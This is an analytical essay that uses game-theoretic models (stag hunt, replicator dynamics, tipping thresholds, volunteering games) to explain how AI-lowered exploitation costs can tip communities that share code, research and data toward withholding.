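# How cheaper exploitation drives retreat from openness in shared knowledge commons

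## Shared knowledge and the ways it can be exploited

On 14 April 2026 Cal.com, which makes appointment-scheduling software, announced that it would stop publishing the source code of its main product. Its co-founder Bailey Pumfleet gave security as the only reason in *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, saying that attackers can now point an AI system at public code and have it search for flaws systematically. The company left a separate version, Cal.diy, open for hobbyists.

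Programmers, mathematicians and the companies that train AI models all have to decide whether to publish their work. Publishing brings them corrections, credit, help and sometimes customers. It also lets people use the work against them or others, and AI has reduced the skill, time and money this takes (the exploitation cost). Whether a lower exploitation cost leads people to keep their work to themselves depends largely on who is harmed and how many others keep sharing.

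### What a knowledge commons is

A commons was originally land that villagers used together. *Understanding Knowledge as a Commons* (Hess and Ostrom, 2007) applies the word to any resource that a group shares and that is subject to social dilemmas, in which each member's own interest conflicts with the group's. It defines knowledge as all intelligible ideas, information and data in whatever form. A knowledge commons is a stock of knowledge that a community produces and shares under some set of rules, written or not. Examples include the published papers of a mathematical field, Wikipedia and the Linux operating system.

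Some writers define a commons as open. The article *Digital commons* reserves the term for online resources that people share in ways that avoid enclosure (conversion into private property) and let everyone use them and build on them. For Hess and Ostrom, a commons need not be open and can turn out well or badly. Their neutral definition is more useful for studying a retreat from openness, because a research community that stops posting drafts in public and circulates them among forty trusted members still has a commons, but with different rules. Withholding includes not only secrecy but also releasing work late, in part, or only to a chosen circle, as Cal.com did when it closed its production code and published a related version.

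### Why knowledge does not run out like grass

Many readers associate the word "commons" with *The Tragedy of the Commons*, in which the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968) described a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one more animal keeps the whole gain from it, while all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing. So each keeps adding animals until the pasture fails.

The story of the overgrazed pasture depends on the pasture being hard to close off and on each person's use leaving less for the next. Hess and Ostrom sort goods by these two properties and call the second subtractability. An idea is also hard to close off, but a physicist who applies the theory of relativity leaves all of it for everyone else. Hess and Ostrom point out that use can even add value. Outsiders who download articles from a university's online archive make the archive more worthwhile, and the free riders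 are the professors who never deposit anything.

A knowledge commons can still fail if people lose the willingness to contribute. Charles Schweik, writing on open-source software in the same volume, observed that programmers have to create and maintain their common resource, whereas the concern with a forest or fishery is usually how to protect one that already exists. A programmer may decide at any time that further work is not worth the trouble. Peter Suber, a philosopher and campaigner for free access to research, distinguished tragic depletion, in which users destroy a common good, from tragic stalemate, in which nobody creates it because nobody wants to go first. He also noted that authors can rarely take back work they have released, since copies spread beyond their reach. A retreat from openness therefore leaves most existing work available but cuts off the supply of new work, so the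 damage may take years to show.

In a knowledge commons, reviewers' attention and the credit for being first are limited, like grass in a shared pasture. A reviewer who spends an evening on a worthless submission cannot spend it on a good one, and a theorem has only one first proof. Both limits matter for the kinds of exploitation described below.

### Open access and governed commons

Hardin's pasture also has no rules, which Hess and Ostrom list first among his mistakes. Hardin described open access, where anyone may take anything. He also assumed that the herdsmen hardly talk to one another, that they think only of their immediate self-interest, and that the only cures are private ownership and government control. In her field research, Ostrom found commons that had lasted for generations under boundaries, monitoring and graduated penalties that users could help shape. In *Extension of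 The Tragedy of the Commons*, Hardin (1998) accepted that the most serious mistake in his original essay was leaving out the word "unmanaged", but he still held that an unmanaged commons under growing demand ends in ruin.

"Open access" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. In scholarly publishing, it means that anyone may read and reuse an article without paying or asking. The author often keeps the copyright and can still act against a plagiarist. Open-source software also has owners and rules. Under a copyleft licence, anyone may use and modify a program, but any modified versions they share must be on the same terms. The right to read the code doesn't include a right to change the official version, because a project's maintainers decide what goes into the next release.

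A group that feels exposed can change who may read, who may contribute, or what users owe in return without having to stop publishing. Which of these changes helps depends on the kind of exploitation the group faces.

### Five kinds of exploitation

Exploitation here means use of shared work that harms the sharer or third parties, or that takes away the return the sharer counted on. Williams (2026), in *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons*, borrows two threats from the legal scholar Yochai Benkler: defectors, who appropriate the wealth of a commons for private gain, and incompetents, whose participation is a net loss to the community. This section builds on that pair but divides exploitation into five kinds, because the pair lumps together harms to very different people and has no obvious place for an attacker who only wants to get into someone's computer.

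The simplest way to exploit shared knowledge is to finish and publish someone's work before they do, which researchers call scooping. For example, a mathematician posts a half-finished proof, and a stranger with an AI system completes it and publishes first. The mathematician loses the credit and bears nearly all the harm, while the rest of the field gets the theorem sooner. That gives the mathematician a strong personal reason not to share next time, even though the scooping may have benefited the public.

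A criminal can also have an AI system search a public program for a weakness, then break into the computers that run it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working exploit, so disclosure embargoes, the agreed periods of secrecy in which maintainers prepare a fix, now protect less than they did. The program's users are harmed first, and how much the sharer is harmed depends on the sharer's business. Cal.com holds its customers' data, so it would lose customers after a break-in. A volunteer whose code is used in other people's products would lose some reputation and spend a few weekends on repairs. The same flaw can therefore give Cal.com a reason to close its code but give the volunteer hardly any.

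When a company trains a chatbot on a forum's answers and the forum's readers then take their questions to the chatbot, the company has used the work without return. Whether this harms the sharer depends on what the sharer expected. The authors Suber describes want as many free readers as they can get, and lose nothing to them. A forum volunteer who hoped for thanks and corrections, or a firm that gave away code to attract customers, loses the reciprocal return, the benefits that go only to those who share. Williams compares the payments to authors whose work was used for training with the trillions in revenue that AI companies hope for. He puts those payments in the low billions of dollars, mostly from a $1.5 billion settlement over books between authors and the AI company Anthropic. The comparison is uneven because the payments are already promised while the revenue may never arrive, and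 many of those authors never expected payment. Lost exchange may matter more than lost royalties. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), discussing Stack Overflow, the main public repository of programming answers, argues that people who settle a question privately with an assistant no longer reason in public, where others could learn from them. This harms future readers as well as the volunteers. The paper also allows that people may spend the time they save on harder problems and publish the solutions, which could offset some or all of the loss.

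Flooding a project with low-quality submissions uses up reviewers' time but leaves the shared knowledge intact. For example, someone might have an AI system write fifty plausible but useless bug reports and send them all to an open-source project, where volunteers must then read them. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, relays a warning that AI coding tools are adding to this work at projects that often lack reliable funding. Maintainers can respond by restricting who may submit while leaving the code public, so flooding gives them much less reason to hide the code than to restrict submissions.

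The last kind of exploitation is copying or misusing a capability. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned parameters that let anyone run and modify it, a rival can sell a service built on them, or a fraudster can strip out the safeguards. The rival takes sales from the developer, while the fraudster harms other people and affects the developer only through the law, its reputation or its conscience. Withholding the weights does not fully prevent copying, because a competitor can train its own model on the original's outputs, a method known as distillation.

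Individuals can lose a capability in much the same way. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), 61 professionals in human resources, marketing, sales and management completed a simulated work task, such as negotiating a customer's discount. Software then distilled each person's output, reasoning and conversations into a reusable "skill". Participants were randomly assigned to one of two groups, one deciding whether human professionals could reuse their skill and the other whether AI systems could. Fewer agreed to AI reuse. Participants in the human group talked more about helping others, while those in the AI group talked more about losing control and being replaced. The sample is small and nobody's job was at stake. But the procedure was otherwise the same in both groups, so the difference in willingness comes from who would use the knowledge.

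People stop sharing because of harm to themselves, so they may withhold work that would benefit others or keep releasing work that hurts others. A mathematician may hide a draft even though everyone else would have benefited if a stranger had completed it. A model developer with no sales to lose may go on publishing weights that help fraudsters. So a fall in the number of people who share does not by itself prove that sharing had become harmful, nor does steady sharing prove that it is safe.

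### Payoffs, equilibria and imitation

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can help analyze whether one person's withdrawal leads others to withdraw. A payoff is a number representing everything a player gets from an outcome, good and bad. A sharer's payoff includes the reciprocal return minus the exposure loss, which is the chance that someone exploits the work multiplied by the damage. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 is an exposure loss of 2. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

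In a simple example, two research groups each hold half-finished results. The table gives illustrative payoffs for one group, and the other group's payoffs are the same.

| | The other group shares | The other group withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Share | 4 | 0 |
| Withhold, when exploitation is cheap | 5 | 1 |
| Withhold, when exploitation is costly | 3 | 1 |

When exploitation is cheap, a group that withholds its own results can read its rival's, finish the work and publish first, for a payoff of 5. Withholding then earns more than sharing whatever the other group does. It earns 5 rather than 4 if the other group shares, and 1 rather than 0 if it does not. Both groups therefore withhold and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 4 each by sharing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and mutual withholding is its only Nash equilibrium.

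There is a known way around this result. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) builds on 2004 work by Moshe Tennenholtz, who showed that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be an equilibrium when the players are programs that can read each other's code. Each program can make its cooperation conditional on the other's. Licences and data-sharing agreements are a rough human counterpart, but they are much weaker because people can sign them and then break them.

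If finishing a rival's work takes months of skilled labour, and a group that withholds also misses the comments and credit that sharing would have brought, withholding against a sharer yields only 3. Sharing is then the better reply to a group that shares, while withholding remains the better reply to a group that withholds, so the game has two equilibria. Game theorists call it a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only together but may each desert to catch a hare alone. Which equilibrium the players reach depends on trust. The table's two lower rows show why easier exploitation can do so much damage. The groups want the same things in both games, and sharing together still yields 4, but easier exploitation removes the equilibrium in which both share.

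In practice it can be hard to tell which game people are in. Suber's example of a stalemate is a town where all the shopkeepers want to close on Sundays but none dares to be first. If a shop could gain by being the only one open, the town is in a prisoner's dilemma and needs a law that stays in force. If each owner would rather take the day off once the others do, the town is in a stag hunt, and one well-coordinated start may be enough. Hess and Ostrom find the prisoner's dilemma useful for seeing the incentives in simple situations, but think scholars have overused it as a picture of real communities, whose members can build trust and write new rules.

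Evolutionary game theory does not assume that players calculate which strategy is best. Biologists developed it to explain animal behaviour, where a strategy spreads because the animals that use it leave more offspring. Among people, successful strategies spread by imitation. For example, a doctoral student notices that colleagues who say nothing about their work until publication get the jobs, and starts doing the same. In the replicator equation, the standard mathematical form of this process, strategies with above-average payoffs become more common.

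In a large community whose members deal with one another at random, the rule's effect under the payoffs for costly exploitation depends on how many people already share. If 80 per cent share, a sharer averages 3.2 and a withholder 2.6, so more people take up sharing. If 40 per cent share, a sharer averages 1.6 and a withholder 1.8, so sharing dies out, even though everyone would earn 4 if all shared. Under the payoffs for cheap exploitation, a withholder averages exactly 1 more than a sharer however many people share, so sharing shrinks even if 99 per cent share at the start.

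Once sharing in a stag-hunt community has fallen to 40 per cent, imitation cannot restore it, because the members who withhold do better than those who share. Recovery requires something that changes many members' behaviour at once. Suber proposed that research funders and universities require open publication, and cited surveys in which 71 per cent of authors in 2004, and 81 per cent in 2005, said they would comply. Those surveys covered finished articles, which leave a rival little to complete.

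## A model of when sharing gives way to withholding

In the previous section's stag hunt, sharing spread when 80 per cent of the community shared and died out when 40 per cent did, with the threshold at exactly half. A slightly fuller model shows what determines that threshold and how far it moves when exploitation gets cheaper. The model's round numbers are illustrative, chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, and do not describe any real community.

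### Payoffs and the tipping threshold

Suppose that a fraction x of a community shares its work and everyone else withholds it. Sharers receive a reciprocal return r·x, where r is what a sharer would get if everybody shared. The return grows with x because each additional sharer corrects mistakes and passes on credit. Sharing also takes effort c, mostly the time needed to make work usable by strangers. A sharer also bears an exposure loss q·L, where q is the chance that someone exploits the work and L is the resulting damage. A sharer therefore earns r·x − c − q·L. A withholder earns a fixed amount s, the advantage of keeping work private, such as a head start on the next result.

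Withholders can read what others have released as easily as sharers can, so this benefit adds the same amount to both payoffs and cancels when people compare them. It may be the largest benefit of all, and a community that loses it is much worse off, but it gives no individual a reason to share. Pronk, Wiersma and colleagues (2015), in *A game theoretic analysis of research data sharing*, modelled researchers who give up some of their own payoff to share a dataset that anyone can then reuse. Each researcher always did better by not sharing, although sharers and non-sharers were both better off when almost everyone shared. In our notation, r is zero in such a community, and no number of sharers can make sharing the better choice for an individual.

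In the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978, a strategy's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The average here is x times the sharer's payoff plus (1 − x) times the withholder's. Subtracting it from the sharer's payoff leaves (1 − x) times the difference between the two, and multiplying by x gives the change in the number of sharers:

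dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r·x − c − q·L − s)

The part x(1 − x) affects only the speed. It is zero when everybody or nobody shares, because people who imitate one another need examples of both strategies, and it is largest when the community is evenly split. The last bracket sets the direction. It equals zero when x reaches

x* = (s + c + q·L) / r

This is the tipping threshold, the proportion of the community that must share for sharing to be worthwhile. Sharing spreads to everyone if the proportion is above the threshold and dies out if it is below. The numerator is the total a person gives up by sharing, including the private advantage s, and the denominator is the benefit they would get back if everyone shared.

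### What cheaper exploitation does to the threshold

Suppose that each piece of shared work has one potential exploiter, whose gain from using it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10. The exploiter acts only if the gain exceeds the exploitation cost, k, so the chance of exploitation is q = 1 − k/10. With r = 10, c = 1, s = 2 and L = 8, the threshold changes with k as follows.

| Exploitation cost k | Chance of exploitation q | Exposure loss q·L | Tipping threshold x* |
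|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 7.2 | 1.02 |

Each one-unit drop in the exploitation cost k raises the threshold by eight percentage points. When k falls below 1.25, the threshold exceeds 1 and sharing fails even if everyone does it. At k = 1, for example, a member of a community where everyone shares earns 10 − 1 − 7.2 = 1.8 but could earn 2 by withholding. When k is above 1.25, full sharing and full withholding are both stable, and the community's starting point determines which one it reaches.

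A community where 60 per cent of members share will shift to withholding once k falls below 6.25, where the threshold reaches 0.60. An established community where nearly everyone shares would keep sharing after the same fall. The speed of the fall therefore matters. If k drops slowly, a young community at 60 per cent has time to grow towards full sharing before the threshold overtakes its share of sharers. If a new AI system cuts k from 9 to 5 in one season, the threshold jumps to 0.70 and sharing in the same community collapses.

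The damage L differs a great deal between sharers, as the contrast between Cal.com and the volunteer programmer suggested. With L = 1 instead of 8, the threshold rises only from 0.31 at k = 9 to 0.39 at k = 1, so a fall in k barely affects someone with little to lose. AI can lower L as well as k, because maintainers can use it to find and repair their own flaws. If that halves L from 8 to 4, the threshold at k = 1 is 0.66 instead of 1.02, and a community that would have collapsed may survive.

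Two other changes also raise the threshold. First, r falls when readers take their questions to a chatbot instead of to the people who wrote the answers. With k held at 9, halving r to 5 doubles the threshold to 0.76. Second, AI may increase the number of people able to exploit a piece of work. For example, any graduate student with an AI system might be able to attempt a half-finished proof that only two specialists could have completed before. With three potential exploiters whose gains are independent, the work is safe only if all three stay away, so q = 1 − (k/10)³. At k = 5, that gives q = 0.875 and a threshold of 1.00, compared with 0.70 for a single exploiter.

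### Why recovery is harder than collapse

Suppose k falls from 9 to 5 and sharing unravels in the community that began at 60 per cent. By the time some remedy restores k to 9, only 5 per cent still share. The threshold returns to 0.38, far above 5 per cent, so sharing keeps shrinking. Even at k = 10, where no one exploits anything, the threshold is 0.30, because sharing still takes time and withholding still has its private advantage. Raising k therefore cannot bring sharing back. Physicists and economists call this hysteresis, meaning that the state of a system depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

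The same asymmetry applies to rules. According to *The take it or leave it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, an institution that rewards or punishes may protect a co-operative society from free riders but be unable to convert a society of free riders, except at a cost that may be prohibitive. Cheaper exploitation also makes sharing harder to restart. The proportion of the community that a campaign has to bring in before it can stop rises from 38 per cent at k = 9 to 70 per cent at k = 5.

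*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related model of AI research and peer review to show that a temporary effort can still have a lasting effect. Authors either write papers designed to be accepted or do riskier exploratory work, and reviewers either read carefully or rely on superficial signals of quality. Careless reviewing makes papers designed for acceptance more rewarding to write, and having many such papers makes careless reviewing more tempting. The model therefore has a good and a bad stable state. In a numerical example that starts with 80 per cent of authors and reviewers following the bad practice, a reward for careful reviewing restores the good state if it lasts about 43 units of the model's time. If the reward ends sooner, the community returns to the bad state. These units don't correspond to real time, so the figure can't be used to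 set the length of a real programme. The stopping rule does apply to real programmes, and it depends on how many people have changed their behaviour and hardly at all on how much money has been spent.

Chance can also return a community to sharing, mainly if the community is small. The replicator equation describes a population so large that individual accidents average out. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021), in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*, simulated 100 researchers who decide whether to follow ethical guidelines, sometimes copy a less successful colleague, and occasionally switch at random. Guidelines worked only if enough members of a group followed them. The random switches helped to make co-operation viable, and it did best in small groups where co-operating required little sacrifice and members thought failure likely to bring large losses. If three members of an eight-person seminar start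 circulating drafts again, sharing rises from zero to nearly 38 per cent, whereas the same rise in a field of eight thousand would take three thousand people.

### Telling a tipping point from a gradual decline

Sharing can fall even in a community that has no tipping point. Suppose sharers receive a fixed benefit of 7 however many others share, but differ in how much exploitation would hurt them. Let L range evenly from 0 to 16, so that its average is still 8, and keep c and s as before. Each person shares if q·L is less than 4. Everyone shares at k = 9, half do at k = 5 and 28 per cent do at k = 1. There is no threshold, and people who stopped sharing start again if k goes back up.

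The fixed-benefit community and the tipping community could decline along the same line for several years, because tipping also starts slowly. At k = 6 the threshold is 0.62, and a community where 60 per cent share lies just below it, so its members lose little by continuing to share. At 40 per cent, sharing falls eleven times as fast as at 60 per cent.

The best evidence would come from a case where exploitation becomes harder again, for instance because a journal starts guaranteeing credit to whoever posted first. Sharing should then recover under the fixed-benefit model and stay low under the tipping model. Comparing similar communities can also help. If the same AI system reaches twenty subfields with similar exposure, gradual decline would reduce sharing by similar amounts everywhere, while tipping would barely affect the subfields that began with many sharers and eliminate most sharing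 in the others. The most useful measurement would be whether sharers receive more when more of their colleagues share, because the threshold depends on that.

Two separate clusters in the data are weaker evidence of two stable states than they look. *Two scholarly publishing cultures* (Kopitar, Plohl and colleagues, 2024) compares how much European universities publish with MDPI, a newer publisher whose journals are all open access, and with five long-established publishers. The countries formed two groups, with higher MDPI shares mostly in central, southern and eastern Europe and lower shares mostly in the north-west. The distance between the two peaks grew from 0.086 in 2019 to 0.232 in 2023. To explain the split, the paper uses a replicator equation in which the advantage of open-access publishing shrinks as more researchers choose it. It concludes that there are two stable states, one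 where everyone publishes open access and one where no one does.

The equation implies the opposite. If an option loses its advantage as it becomes popular, researchers move towards it when it is rare and away from it when it is common, and they settle on a stable mixture. Two stable extremes require an advantage that grows with popularity, as r·x does. A simpler explanation for the clusters is that researchers in the two groups of countries face different incentives. The paper's figures support this explanation, since a country's MDPI share correlates at −0.93 with its innovation score and at −0.86 with its score for low perceived corruption.

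In many communities, sharers and withholders also coexist for decades, which the simple threshold model does not allow. Aydogmus and Gürpinar (2022), in *Science, Technology and Institutional Change in Knowledge Production*, model the relation between science and technology as a conflict between rival norms of openness and secrecy. They argue that static two-player games cannot represent this conflict but that games among many players can. Those games have several possible outcomes, including one in which both norms survive. They relate the stable outcomes to intellectual property policy and to how much knowledge people codify, or write down, instead of holding it as personal skill. The paper is about the tension between open science and exclusive rights, so it does not settle what cheaper exploitation would do.

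Sharers and withholders can coexist in the threshold model if sharers compete for attention. If the return is 20x − 18x² instead of 10x, early sharers help one another a great deal, while later ones mostly compete with those already sharing. Sharing then settles at 87 per cent instead of 100 when k = 9, at 79 per cent when k = 8 and at 65 per cent when k = 7. Once k falls below about 6.8, sharing is not worthwhile at any level and falls to zero. A straight line fitted to the first three figures would wrongly predict that 55 per cent still share at k = 6.

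Gradual decline and tipping can thus be stages of a single process, so a slow decline in sharing may still end in collapse. The size of the shock a community can recover from gives a better warning. At k = 9, sharing recovers unless it drops from 87 per cent to below 24 per cent, but at k = 7 a drop from 65 to below 46 per cent is enough to prevent recovery. A field that takes longer to recover after each scandal or security scare may be close to tipping even though most of its members still share.

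### Exploiters inside the community

So far the exploiters have been outsiders, and members have chosen only whether to share. But exploiters are often members themselves, such as a colleague who reads everyone's drafts and circulates none. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, *Science*, 2002) presents a now-standard model of voluntary co-operation that includes such members and also lets players stay out altogether.

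From time to time, N randomly chosen players get the chance to join a common project. A co-operator joins and contributes 1 to a pool. A defector joins and contributes nothing. A loner declines and receives a small guaranteed payoff, σ. The pool is multiplied by a factor m (written r in the paper, but r is already used here) and divided equally among the S players who joined, whether or not they contributed. If n of them are co-operators, each defector gets m·n/S and each co-operator gets m·n/S − 1. A player who is the only one to join receives σ.

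Defectors do better than co-operators in every group, yet co-operation does not disappear for good. When most players co-operate, defecting pays best. When most defect, the pool is nearly empty, and players do better as loners. When most are loners, the few who join form small groups, and there co-operating pays again. Each strategy gives way to the next, as in rock, paper, scissors. This cycle requires 0 < σ < m − 1, so staying out must be better than joining a group of defectors but worse than joining a group of co-operators. If m is also greater than 2, all three strategies persist in endless cycles. If m is 2 or less, loners dominate for long periods, with short bursts of co-operation between them. According to EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games*, an online explanation of the model, Semmann and colleagues confirmed the cycles in an experiment published in 2003.

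Co-operation returns in small groups because each contributor gets back more of what they put in. With a multiplication factor of m = 3, someone who contributes 1 to a group of five gets back 0.60 of it, but in a group of two they get back 1.50. A contributor gains whenever the group has fewer than m participants. A defector in a pair still earns more than a co-operating partner, but strategies spread according to their average payoffs across all groups. Hauert and colleagues give an example with groups of ten and m = 5. In one group, eight co-operators earn 3 each and two defectors earn 4 each. In another, two co-operators earn 0 each and eight defectors earn 1 each. Across the two groups, co-operators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6, because most co-operators are in the group that does well.

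Even with the freedom to leave, players in the large mixed population do no better on average than if the common project had never existed, because each strategy's average payoff over a whole cycle equals σ, the loner's income. Players keep changing strategy without gaining from it, which is why the title refers to the Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place. Co-operators do better when players interact only with their neighbours on a grid. With σ = 1, they then survive whenever m exceeds 2, but they need an m of about 3.9 on a grid where everyone must take part.

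Small circles of researchers resemble this game. Forty mathematicians who circulate drafts among themselves can stop, and a few of them can start again with people they trust. Public release is different because someone who stops publishing can go on reading, so a withholder on the open web is never a loner in the model's sense. A criminal who scans public code for flaws never joined the project at all. As contributors drop out, the number of potential exploiters stays the same, while the reciprocal return shrinks. With k = 5, the last person still sharing in the threshold model earns −5 and a withholder earns 2, so a mass departure does not make sharing attractive again.

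The optional game also divides its pool among the participants, but a published theorem doesn't need to be divided. A smaller circle instead helps people who share knowledge because fewer outsiders see the work. In the earlier example, cutting the number of potential exploiters from three to one at k = 5 lowered the threshold from 1.00 to 0.70. Even then, being free to join or leave may not be enough to sustain co-operation. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, simulated players who look at the reputations of a group's members before deciding whether to take part. Co-operation failed when the group had to accept every candidate, and lasted when all existing members had to approve a newcomer. This result is less favourable to voluntary participation than that of Hauert and colleagues, and it suggests that their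 cycles depend on details of the model that real communities may not share.

### When the shared stock runs down

In all these models, the payoffs change only when something outside the community changes them. In a real commons, people's behaviour also changes the payoffs, because it alters the resource on which they depend. *Evolutionary games with environmental feedbacks* gives the example of a fishery, where the reward for intensive fishing depends on how many fish are left, which in turn depends on how many boats fish intensively.

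Weitz, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *An oscillating tragedy of the commons in replicator dynamics with game-environment feedback*, add a second equation for the state of the resource, n, which runs from 0 when the resource is depleted to 1 when it is rich:

dn/dt = n(1 − n)(θ·x − (1 − x))

Here x is the fraction of co-operators, and θ is how quickly co-operators restore the resource relative to how quickly defectors deplete it. With θ = 2, the resource improves whenever more than a third of the population co-operates. In the basic version, defectors do better when the resource is rich, and co-operators do better when it is depleted. Defectors therefore spread and deplete a rich resource, and then co-operators spread and restore it. Under some payoffs, these swings grow until the system spends almost all its time close to one extreme or another. Under others, they die down, and the population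 settles with the resource in middling condition.

The outcome depends on the payoffs when the resource is depleted. If defecting still gives the highest payoff then, co-operation disappears. If the depleted state is a stag hunt, where co-operating gives the higher payoff only when enough others co-operate, the system also ends with universal defection and an exhausted resource, even if it starts with many co-operators. The community can avoid this only if co-operating gives the higher payoff to someone surrounded by defectors, and even that does not guarantee success. In two of the paper's examples, a lone co-operator in the depleted state gets a payoff of 1. The cycles persist in the example where a defector in that state gets 0.75 and settle in the one where a defector gets 0.05, although the examples also differ in their rich-state payoffs. The speed at which the resource changes affects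 the route but not the final outcome.

For a knowledge commons, n could stand for how current the shared stock is, since libraries go unmaintained and answers go out of date. The threshold model is in the unfavourable position here, because r·x is zero when nobody else shares, so a lone sharer does worse than a withholder however neglected the stock has become. To restart sharing from nothing, that person would need an extra benefit greater than s + c + q·L, which is 3.8 at k = 9, 7 at k = 5 and 10.2 at k = 1. Neglect may provide part of this benefit, since the first person to publish a reliable guide in an abandoned field may attract unusual attention, and a funder could provide the rest. If the two together fall short, and if the stock of knowledge behaves like the resource in the model, the slow ageing of published work delays the loss without preventing it.

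Recent models apply the same idea to AI. In *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026), people can do a joint task themselves, do it with AI, or do nothing. As more people use AI, its output gets worse because developers train new systems on the output of older ones. This decline is called model collapse. If people would have done the task without AI and the loss of quality is severe, the population settles into a mixture of human work and AI use that leaves everyone worse off than before AI arrived. With the paper's payoffs for such a task, half the population uses AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25.

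The result depends on a firm link between heavy use and declining quality, which a developer could weaken by filtering training data or paying for fresh human work. People in the model harm the common stock by no longer putting effort into it, and they have no reason to hide anything. A different model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) leads to a similar conclusion. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes that model as one in which AI agents replace what people would have found out for themselves and add nothing to public knowledge, so a community can get stuck with little knowledge in common. It objects that the model assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and that the result depends on how readily people cut back their effort, which nobody has measured. If AI systems also add to the shared stock, the stock need not run down.

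Leaving the game and wearing out the resource can also operate together. Shuvo and Kabir (2024) combined the two mechanisms in *Investigating the impact of environmental feedback on the optional prisoner's dilemma* and found coexistence, cycles and chaotic swings, depending on the strength of the feedback. A model with so many possible outcomes can fit almost any community's history after the fact, and it cannot predict anything without independent measurements of the payoffs.

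### What these models leave out

The players in these models do not think ahead, and Hauert and colleagues state that their game involves no anticipation. Real people form expectations, which can start a collapse before the payoffs justify it. In a community at k = 5, where the threshold is 0.70 and 75 per cent share, sharing will grow if left alone. But if a prominent member announces a withdrawal and everyone expects a third of the sharers to follow, each person foresees a community at 50 per cent, where a sharer earns 0 and a withholder earns 2, so all of them have a reason to leave at once. Foresight can also help, because people who see the danger, unlike players who only imitate, can agree in advance to stay.

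The threshold model treats everyone alike, but a community is less stable when some members have more to lose than others. With the original reciprocal return of 10x, the damage L again ranges evenly from 0 to 16, still averaging 8. At k = 5, a community of identical people who all share would be stable. With unequal damage, the 12 per cent with most to lose stop sharing first, which reduces the return for everyone else and leads the next most exposed to stop too. If everybody reconsiders once a round, sharing falls from 100 per cent to 88, 72, 52, 28 and then 0. Most of those who leave would have kept sharing if the most exposed members had stayed. Protecting that small minority could therefore do more to sustain sharing than a modest benefit for everyone. Similarly, a company that withdraws because of its own unusual risks may lead people who do not face those risks to withdraw too.

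Li, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data in the Digital Economy*, model three populations with different roles: providers who publish good or poor data, users who take it up or ignore it, and regulators who may reward or fine both. Without regulation, publishing good data benefits a provider only if enough users take it up, so the provider's threshold depends on users rather than on other providers. Because the model includes the possible loss of privacy in a provider's fixed cost of sharing good data, it cannot show what happens when cheaper exploitation makes that loss more likely.

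Treating the choice as one between sharing and withholding is a simplification. A researcher can publish a theorem and keep back the method, or release a partial result to claim priority, and a community may respond to exposure by changing what it releases long before anyone stops sharing. Many mathematicians and programmers also share because they think it right, or because their colleagues would think less of them if they did not. Suppose that these motives are worth 2 to a sharer. The threshold at k = 5 then falls from 0.70 to 0.50, and a community at 60 per cent that would have collapsed survives. These motives may weaken as fewer people share and secrecy becomes ordinary. A model that counts only material payoffs would then predict the community's collapse too early, and underestimate its speed once the norm weakened.

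## Why rivals publish unfinished results

In the threshold model, a sharer's return depends on how many colleagues also share, but credit for a discovery does not. By convention, credit for a result goes to the first person to publish it, which is known as the priority rule. A mathematician who posts the first proof of a theorem therefore gets the credit even if every colleague is secretive. The rule can lead rivals to share their findings long before a project is finished, but under other conditions it leads them to hide those findings.

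### Why only the first gets credit

Scientists cared about priority before journals existed. In 1610 Galileo announced in an anagram that he had seen Saturn as a triple star, so he could later prove he had seen it first without telling rivals what to look for. *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science* (Heesen, 2017) takes the story from the sociologist Robert Merton, who used the word "communist" for scientists' norm of sharing their findings. The first scientific journals appeared in 1665, when many scientists still valued secrecy, and helped establish this norm.

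The standard economic explanation of the priority rule comes from Dasgupta and David (1994), in *Toward a New Economics of Science*, and Barba Navaretti, Dasgupta and colleagues (1996) restated and extended it in *On Institutions That Produce and Disseminate Knowledge*. Those who pay for research cannot observe how hard a scientist works, but they can check a published result, so they reward success rather than effort. They can rarely reward runners-up, because a loser could copy the winner's result and claim to have found it independently. The winner therefore takes all the credit, and this priority is a form of property that a scientist can acquire only by making the knowledge public.

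A contest with a single winner would leave most entrants with nothing, so universities also pay scholars a salary, usually for teaching. Scholars without such support may have to earn a living from knowledge they keep secret. Barba Navaretti and colleagues contrast European scholars, whom the Church supported, with medieval Indian logicians, who had to attract patrons and paying pupils. The logicians shared less of their knowledge, and important systems of logic were largely lost when they died. Dasgupta and David warned that if funding fell, the institutions of open science could prove more fragile than people usually suppose.

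This explanation works best for finished results. Barba Navaretti and colleagues acknowledge that scientists are reluctant to disclose partial results, because rivals may use them to reach the more important ones, but they do not work out when that fear should outweigh the credit for publishing. In one of their examples, a team at Bell Laboratories built a working transistor in December 1947. The inventors wanted to publish and secure priority, while the laboratory wanted to understand the device better before filing patents. Bell kept the discovery secret for about seven months. By one estimate, some twenty-five organisations could have built a transistor just from knowing it was possible.

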